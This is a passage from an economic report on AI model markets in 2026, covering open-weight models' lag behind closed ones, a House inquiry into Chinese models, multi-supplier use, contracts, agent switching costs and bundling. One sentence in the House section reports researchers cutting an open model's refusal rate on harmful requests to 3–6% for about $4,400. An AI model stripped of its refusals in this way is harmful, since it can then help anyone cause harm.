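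China also expects to benefit from wide use. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), an analysis for a commission that advises Congress, describes a cycle in which adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. This cycle resembles a network effect, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta followed its leaked LLaMA model with Llama 2 in the summer of 2023. SemiAnalysis considers the largest version of Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier.

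DeepSeek went further in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that Epoch AI found rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. Shares in Nvidia and other chip makers fell sharply because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. The shares recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced large new investments, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Business spending on AI rose steeply over the next year and a half, so cheap models had not reduced demand for computing.

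Meta then stopped leading the open developers. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an API without releasing the weights. Three months later Moonshot announced K3, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The market reaction resembled the one to R1. On 17 July, the day after the announcement, share indexes in South Korea and Taiwan fell by more than 6% and Japan's fell by 4%, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). The Nasdaq lost 1.4%. The Next Web attributed the fall to several causes, including weak company earnings and the war in Iran, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of K3's importance. Investors were also reacting to a model that nobody outside Moonshot could inspect until the weights were released on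 27 July.

Demand for K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity so badly that the company stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours of the launch. A developer short of chips can gain from releasing its weights, because other companies can then serve the customers it has to turn away.

### How far behind the best closed models

Epoch AI estimates how far open models trail closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The time since that date is the open model's lag, which averaged four months.

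The measured lag depends on what counts as clearly better. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by the stricter standard K2.6 was at least five months behind.

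The average difference in score was eight points, about as much as OpenAI's flagship improved between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By that measure, open models were more than eight months behind.

Other estimates vary with the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI* uses a single index from Artificial Analysis to measure how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more specialised results.

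| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI* | One index, for GLM-5.2 in June | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
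| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. Epoch AI lists this as one reason its estimate may be too low. Another is that closed developers do not always release their strongest models.

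The gap has probably widened a little since R1. The LessWrong post found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four. But that rise is smaller than the difference between Epoch AI's two tests for the same period. K3 may have narrowed the gap in July, but the October result, which covers the newer GLM-5.3, shows no lasting narrowing, at least in cyber skills.

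The House committee drew a more alarming conclusion from a finding about Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), the developer of GLM-5.3. Zhipu's newest model could reportedly build cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its own developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds". But a five-month lag is close to six, and Epoch AI estimates the lag for cyber skills at six to seven months.

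### More use than revenue

The lag of several months between open and closed models matters a lot for some work and hardly at all for the rest. Menlo Ventures found that open models' share of business use rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while they received 4% of spending. Developers of closed models therefore collect nearly all the money that could fund their next models, even though customers do a growing share of their work without them.

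Together the two figures suggest that open models limit prices mainly for simpler work. Suppose a cloud company charges $2 to answer a batch of customer questions with an open model, and a closed model's fewer mistakes would save the customer $1. The closed developer can charge at most $3. If the open model also cost $2 for a difficult programming job but its errors took $30 to repair, the closed developer could charge up to $32. DoorDash, the food delivery company, divides its work this way, using Anthropic's models for the hardest tasks and Moonshot's for lighter ones.

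Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that current trends will continue, with open models gaining share in repetitive automation. It also names one technical area where closed developers could pull ahead, perhaps by training on feedback from their users. In web search, extra user data brought only small gains, but the two companies involved already had a great deal of it.

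Du estimated that DeepSeek alone had 13% of sales, more than three times Menlo Ventures' figure for all open models. The two series aren't directly comparable, and neither can fully count the use of models that companies download and run on their own servers.

### The House investigation

The House investigation showed how large this uncounted use can be. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China began asking American companies about Chinese open-weight models, and they published their report on 20 November. Airbnb and DoorDash both used such models without paying a Chinese developer. Airbnb told the chairmen that customised Qwen models on American servers handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families with computing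 and operating costs of at least $5,000 each.

The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model. Anysphere's customers would have appeared in spending data as buyers of an American product.

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But a download takes minutes and may never lead to use, so this share is better evidence of developers' interest than of market power.

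The chairmen compared Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models in a product for buyers, and a national effort to build American open-weight models.

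Their evidence for lasting dependence is weak. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately. The security concerns do not depend on how easily companies can switch. Researchers cut the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

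The chairmen's recommendations do not bind anyone unless Congress or the administration acts on them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the US government was restricting Chinese models through government purchasing rules and technical defences, without a general ban. Most private companies could keep using the models even if the government adopted the recommendations.

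### When openness helps the incumbent

Being open can also strengthen a developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-period mathematical model to show when this happens. In the first period, a developer sells access to its AI model to a customer that builds an application on it. In the second, a rival developer arrives and the customer chooses between them.

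The customer pays to adapt the AI model. In the first period, reaching quality Q costs cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant and η measures the openness of the model's weights, documentation and tools. By lowering this cost, openness encourages the customer to use the first model more. But some of the published knowledge also helps the customer adopt the rival's model later, cutting that cost by the same factor of 1 + η.

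Experience has the opposite effect. The customer's staff learn how the first model behaves, which divides the later cost of adapting it by 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of learning. In the second period, both developers charge the same low fee and are equally open, so the customer stays if kQ is at least η.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with a customer that earns 5 per unit of use, a developer that can charge 2.50 or 0.50, and openness that can range from 0 to 1.5. With their numbers, the formulas give these results:

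| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | First openness | Customer's later choice | Developer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.50 | 1.50 | Leaves | 7.8 |
| 0.21 | "Defend" | 2.50 | 0.36 | Stays | 8.1 |
| 0.25 | "Dominate" | 0.50 | 1.29 | Stays | 9.0 |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer would cost the developer too much, so it opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. When learning is stronger, the developer restricts openness to make the rival harder to adopt. When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts its fee, and the customer uses the model so much that its experience keeps it from leaving even though the model is fairly open.

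A law requiring full openness could backfire in the last case. The developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would return to the high fee. The customer's use in the first period would then fall by about 40%. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the loss outweighs the benefit of having a rival that is easier to adopt. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models.

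Openness strengthens the incumbent only if learning is strong and hard to transfer, and the developer can charge for later use. Alibaba can charge when customers run Qwen on its cloud, but it earns nothing from Airbnb, however much Airbnb's engineers learn about Qwen. Moonshot's new licence lets it collect fees from large cloud companies, which brings it closer to the developer in the model.

The model also assumes the competing AI models are about equally capable. For difficult work, a capability gap of several months could matter more than experience. No one has yet measured k, though Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of practice with one AI model and comparing their costs on new tasks.

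### A limit on prices that depends on sponsors

In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. Composer 2 supports the claim about competition, because starting from open weights let Anysphere offer its own coding model without paying for the first and most expensive stage of training. Even the House chairmen recognised, in a July letter to DoorDash published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that Chinese models give companies an alternative to a few proprietary ones.

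The opposing argument is that open-weight competition depends on somebody continuing to pay for new models. Meta stopped releasing weights with its newest model, and Alibaba has offered some of its stronger models, including Qwen3-Max, only through an API. Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to its leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. If it imposed them, American companies would have few good substitutes, since the highest-ranked American open model stood tenth in a ranking cited by the House committees, behind six Chinese ones.

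If sponsors stopped releasing open models, those already released would remain available, and competition among hosts would keep today's abilities cheap. That would do little to limit the price of the best models two years later. Open models therefore restrain prices permanently for work that existing models can do, but for harder work they do so only as long as sponsors keep releasing new ones.

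Chromium, the open code behind Google's Chrome browser, is a precedent for both arguments, since it let newcomers build browsers cheaply but depended on Google, which kept most of the users. Open-weight developers are in a weaker position than Google was. A company that builds a browser on Chromium needs Google's updates to keep up with the web, while a company that downloads a model can run the same version for years. Moonshot and Alibaba also have no route to American customers comparable to Google's home page. Cloud platforms that host the models, and applications such as Cursor that offer them under their own names, are closer to Google's position. If a few of those companies came to control access, the market could become concentrated even with dozens of free models available.

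## Switching, contracts and distribution in AI

Google and Microsoft kept their leads in search and browsers for years because they controlled how people reached the product and few users switched. AI customers have behaved differently so far. Many businesses pay two developers at once, and a different developer took the lead in the business market in the spring of 2026. But developers are now asking for longer contracts and selling agents that are harder to replace than a chatbot. The largest software companies are also building assistants into products people already have.

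### Businesses that pay two developers

Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, publishes the share of its American business customers that pay each AI developer. The data cover more than 70,000 organisations, many of them in technology (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). The January and April figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, the August figures from its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and the October figures from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

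| 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay any AI company | Pay both (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | 46.8% | 8.6% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 50.6% | 16.1% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | about 55.1% | 28.5% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 28.6% |

The last column is calculated from the others. In October the shares of firms paying Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms paid any AI provider, so at least 28.6% paid both. That is at least half of the firms that paid for AI.

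Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, but OpenAI had more customers in October than in January. So Anthropic grew mostly by becoming a second supplier, or the first supplier for firms new to AI, and much less by replacing OpenAI. But both companies' shares jumped by almost seven points between April and May, to 41% and 39% according to Kitson. Total adoption rose by less than that from March to July, so Ramp probably revised its data, and the overlap between the two companies' customers may have grown less than it seems.

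In late August Kitson reported that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic, but Ramp's final figures for the month showed Anthropic gaining 0.34 points and OpenAI only 0.09. The report was more accurate about spending. OpenAI passed Anthropic on OpenRouter in the week of 7 September (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). In October, Ramp customers' token spending grew 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic.

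Customer counts are also a poor guide to revenue. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. In October, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI and the median firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200, but the table counts each firm once. Ramp's data also leave out free tools, purchases through cloud marketplaces, and large companies that use other card providers.

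Ramp's data are weakest on AI that comes inside other software. Only 4.5% of its customers paid Google for AI in January, but a company that gets Gemini with its office software makes no separate payment for Ramp to count.

### How readily customers substitute

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines what happens to one developer's sales when another releases a better model, which Ramp's table cannot show. It uses daily data on 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of OpenAI's, DeepSeek's and Meta's models did not visibly change. Two new Gemini models gained users within weeks without an obvious loss for any other developer.

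Customers kept paying for Claude even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less ($1.25 per million input tokens, against $3 for Claude) and scored higher on a programming test (72.9%, against 60.4% for Claude without its reasoning mode). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test missed, or that customers stayed because of its brand or how well it worked with their coding tools. The reason matters for forecasting because a quality advantage disappears when a rival improves, but an advantage from working well with customers' tools may last.

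Zhang and colleagues' later study of OpenRouter, which covered more than two and a half years, found that customers moved between companies much more than Fradkin had found. Fradkin's study covered only three months and three releases, one of them free and limited in use.

Fradkin also found that four popular apps, two for programming and two for chatting with characters, each used a mix of models. This is evidence that the apps had not tied themselves to one developer, but weaker evidence that individual users had not, since an app with thousands of users would show a mix even if each person used a single model. OpenRouter's data leave out ChatGPT's own app and the coding tool Cursor, and its customers have chosen a service designed to make changing models easy. In August only 6.4% of the AI-buying firms in Ramp's data used a routing platform of this kind.

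In a survey reported in *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025), 80.4% of the 281 respondents whose organisations used generative AI said their organisation used several underlying models, and 38.4% said it used at least four. But only 0.5% of the people on a Harvard digital institute's mailing list completed the survey, and those who did were probably keener on AI than most. Three of the four researchers work for the consulting firm Charles River Associates and have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on antitrust. The fourth, Farronato, joined an Anthropic advisory council after collecting the data.

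A supplier can dominate a market even when its customers also use competitors. Google kept its lead in search even when most searchers also used other engines. Dominance depends on how much work customers move between suppliers and how quickly.

Companies can now use software called a router to send each request to a suitable model. In tests, *Switchcraft* (2026), a router for agents that call other software, chose correctly 86.4% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less. In one comparison it sent 74% of requests to GPT-5 nano, an OpenAI model, so a company could save money this way without leaving OpenAI.

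Switching models in the middle of a long task is less attractive because the new model has to process everything so far. *MTRouter* (2026) tested a router for tasks with many steps, and its successful runs switched models less often and cost less than those of a competing router. A developer whose model starts a long task is therefore somewhat protected from competitors until the task ends.

### Contracts that customers can leave

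Businesses that pay according to use provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, Kahn reported. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to the company's prospectus.

Companies that sell shares publicly report remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue they have yet to earn. Anthropic's were about $10.8 billion in June 2026, a figure that combines payments received in advance with amounts customers cannot cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter alone. The figure is a good measure of guaranteed revenue, but it is a poor forecast of total revenue because most customers will presumably keep buying without being obliged to.

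Anthropic's suppliers have much firmer contracts than its customers do, and it must pay them about $70.7 billion in the year after September. The share sale that Anthropic (2026) priced on 18 November, at $83 a share, raises about $79 billion before fees, enough to cover roughly a year of those payments if customers left.

Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Suppose a customer does $10 million of work a year with Claude and a rival offers to do the same work for $8 million. A customer without a commitment saves $2 million by leaving. Until its contract ends, a customer that must pay Anthropic at least $7 million a year can profitably move only the other $3 million of work, which saves $600,000.

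Minimum spending contracts would make Anthropic's share more stable without improving its models. Google's default contracts are limited to one year, but no similar rule covers minimum spending on AI.

### What makes an agent hard to replace

A person who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot. Replacing an agent takes more work, because the company must connect the new one to its databases and email, decide what it may do there, and test the results. The old agent may also have stored notes on the company's customers and past decisions. If the new agent cannot read those notes, it starts with less knowledge even if its model is better.

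The cost of switching suppliers can outweigh a lower price. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month for an AI agent and a rival supplier offers equal quality for 20% less. If switching costs $20,000, the company recovers that in a month. If it has to rebuild connections and repeat security checks at a cost of $300,000, it needs 15 months. By then the first supplier will probably have matched the price, as OpenAI did within eight days when Anthropic cut its prices in November. Rapid competition is usually a reason to expect short leads, but it can also protect an existing supplier because customers have too little time to recover the cost of switching.

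Few companies have published estimates of switching costs, and DoorDash's figure of six months applied to a single embedded model. Common standards may make switching easier. Chan and colleagues note that Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software, and that OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. A company that builds a connection to this standard can use it with any of the three, but when it switches it still has to test the new agent and transfer any memory.

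Marshall, in VentureBeat, reported an August 2026 survey of the platforms businesses use to build and coordinate agents. Of the 75 firms using OpenAI's agent tools, 52 (69%) called them their primary platform, compared with 17 of the 45 (38%) using Anthropic's. If these were random samples, the true rates would probably lie between 59% and 80% for OpenAI and between 24% and 52% for Anthropic, so chance alone would not explain the gap.

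But respondents chose to take part, firms using both platforms appear in both groups, and the wave leaned towards mid-sized companies outside technology. Microsoft led the survey in April and May, Anthropic in June and Microsoft again in July. Companies do not rebuild their agents every month, so most of that movement must come from changes in who answered.

Even with those limits, the survey raises a doubt about Anthropic's lead in business spending. Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs at 55%. But of the 162 firms that named a primary agent platform in VentureBeat's survey, only 18 named Anthropic's, compared with 53 for OpenAI's and 39 for Google's. Some firms may be running Claude on a platform that another company controls, which could make Claude easier to replace. The two sources also cover different kinds of company, which could account for much of the difference.

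Investment analysts disagree about how hard it would be for Anthropic's customers to leave. PitchBook (2026) argued that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is so deeply built into customers' systems for testing and releasing software that they would keep it even if a rival had a better model. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treated switching costs as something Anthropic still has to create. Earlier, in the spring, Ramp's economist wrote that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, did the same tasks for less and that the cost of switching was "minimal".

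The spending data fit the second view better. Ramp's customers use fewer tokens at weekends, in the same pattern as their other card spending (Stevens, 2026, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*). Menlo Ventures found that agents account for 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, but people evidently still start and supervise most of the agents Ramp's customers use. An engineer who starts an agent each morning can switch to a different one the next day. The pattern is not conclusive, since an agent built permanently into an office process would also be busiest on weekdays.

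### Assistants inside other products

Google has put Gemini into its search engine, Android phones, the Chrome browser and its office software. Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows, Office and its programming tools. Chan and colleagues, economists at the consulting firm Bates White, compare this with Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows, but they expect weaker effects. People had no reason to use two browsers because all browsers did much the same job, but AI assistants differ, so someone might use Claude for coding and ChatGPT for conversation. That person can open either one in a browser, regardless of which assistant came with the computer. Chan and colleagues add that the lead in AI can shift within months and that researchers can take their knowledge to a new company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

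Their evidence on consumers is thin. They cite a finding that only one in five AI users uses several apps. The claim that people can easily open a rival app resembles the FTC economists' argument about search defaults, which the Bing experiment later undermined. Defaults may matter less in AI because hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT habitually before Google and Microsoft had a good assistant to bundle. Defaults probably matter more for people who haven't yet chosen an assistant.

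The evidence from business software is mixed too. Menlo Ventures reports that established software companies hold 91% of spending on AI tools for IT departments, 88% for data science and 68% for human resources, and that they gained share in all three over the year. Customers in these areas seem to prefer AI from a supplier whose software already holds their data. In coding, however, newer AI companies have 96% of spending, even though Microsoft had the advantage of owning widely used programming tools, which suggests that a good enough product can overcome an established route to customers.

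Model developers also sell directly to customers through their own coding agents. These agents took in $24 billion of the $34 billion that businesses spent on AI coding tools, up from $1 billion a year earlier. Anthropic can reach programmers who already use Claude Code without persuading another company to offer its models.

Anthropic depends heavily on rivals for the sales it doesn't make directly. Amazon's and Google's clouds handled 47% of its sales in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026 (McEachran 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). AT&T depended on the Bell companies in a similar way after 1984. Anthropic is better placed because it can also sell directly, and because Amazon and Google own part of it and gain when it grows. But a business that buys Claude through its cloud supplier can often replace it with another model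 on the same bill.

Employers also set defaults. Ramp has heard from businesses that steer all their staff towards cheaper models unless a task needs a better one. A finance department that reviews its AI bill every month will probably change a default more readily than someone who never looks at their phone's settings.

The court's limits on Google's default contracts also cover its AI apps, but they do not stop Google from promoting Gemini in its own products. Chan and colleagues say that whether such bundling shuts out rivals depends on users' choices and the terms of distribution agreements, and most of those terms are private.

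### Whether use makes the models better

A product that improves with use can turn a small lead into a large one. In *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, Schrepel and Pentland (2023) expected this to happen with general-purpose AI. More users would give a developer more examples for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adjusts a model's behaviour, and more revenue to license exclusive data. Better models would attract more users. Schrepel and Pentland expected the effect to be weaker for models specialised in one industry and weakest for personal assistants, because one person's habits reveal little about another's.

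They also expected the gains to flatten, because a developer learns less from the ten-millionth user than from the first, and thought smaller companies could eventually reach similar quality. Whether smaller companies can do so depends on how the gains flatten. Suppose quality rises by one point each time the number of users doubles. A leader with four times as many users as its rival is then two points ahead, whether they have 4 million and 1 million users or 400 million and 100 million. The rival catches up only if quality approaches a ceiling or customers stop caring about a two-point difference.

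Asoni and colleagues found little sign of such a feedback loop by mid-2025. Users' clicks on results provide a lot of information for improving a search engine, but chatbot conversations provide no equally simple signal of success. They added that training on AI-generated text can make errors accumulate. AI tools also don't usually connect users to one another, so they lack the network effect that helped social networks. Because each answer costs money to produce, most developers charge for their better models, which leaves room for rivals to compete on price.

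OpenAI's history supports them. It had by far the most users from late 2022, but many companies had matched GPT-4 by the autumn of 2024, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business sales with a much smaller consumer audience. If the loop had been strong, OpenAI's lead should have grown.

The loop could still become stronger as agents spread. A coding agent can run a program's tests and record whether they pass, which is a clearer signal than an ordinary conversation provides. Chan and colleagues warn that data from customers who cannot easily leave could become a serious barrier to entry if it improves a product in ways rivals cannot copy. Asoni and colleagues also expect data to matter more as applications rely on proprietary information. But developers would need access to that data, and customers are already resisting. According to Kitson, Anthropic drew criticism for telling users of its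 Fable model that it would keep their data for 30 days, and the data rules seem to have held back the model's sales.

### Signals present and forming

The record of earlier industries suggests checking consumers and businesses separately, because a company can control the route to one and not the other.

| Signal | Consumers | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the route to customers | Forming. Google and Microsoft can promote their own assistants, but ChatGPT still leads. | Forming, and divided among cloud companies, software companies and developers' coding tools |
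| Switching costs | Low, apart from habit and stored memory | Low for simple requests, and rising for agents |
| Binding contracts | Absent | Forming, through multi-year minimums |
| Use of several suppliers | Limited, at about one user in five | Common, at half or more of paying firms |
| Data feedback | Weak | Weak, but plausible in coding |

Businesses' switching costs are the entry most likely to change soon. Outsiders can now track part of that change because Anthropic, as a listed company, has to publish regular accounts. If its remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue it has not yet recognized) grow faster than its revenue over several quarters, customers are becoming less free to leave.
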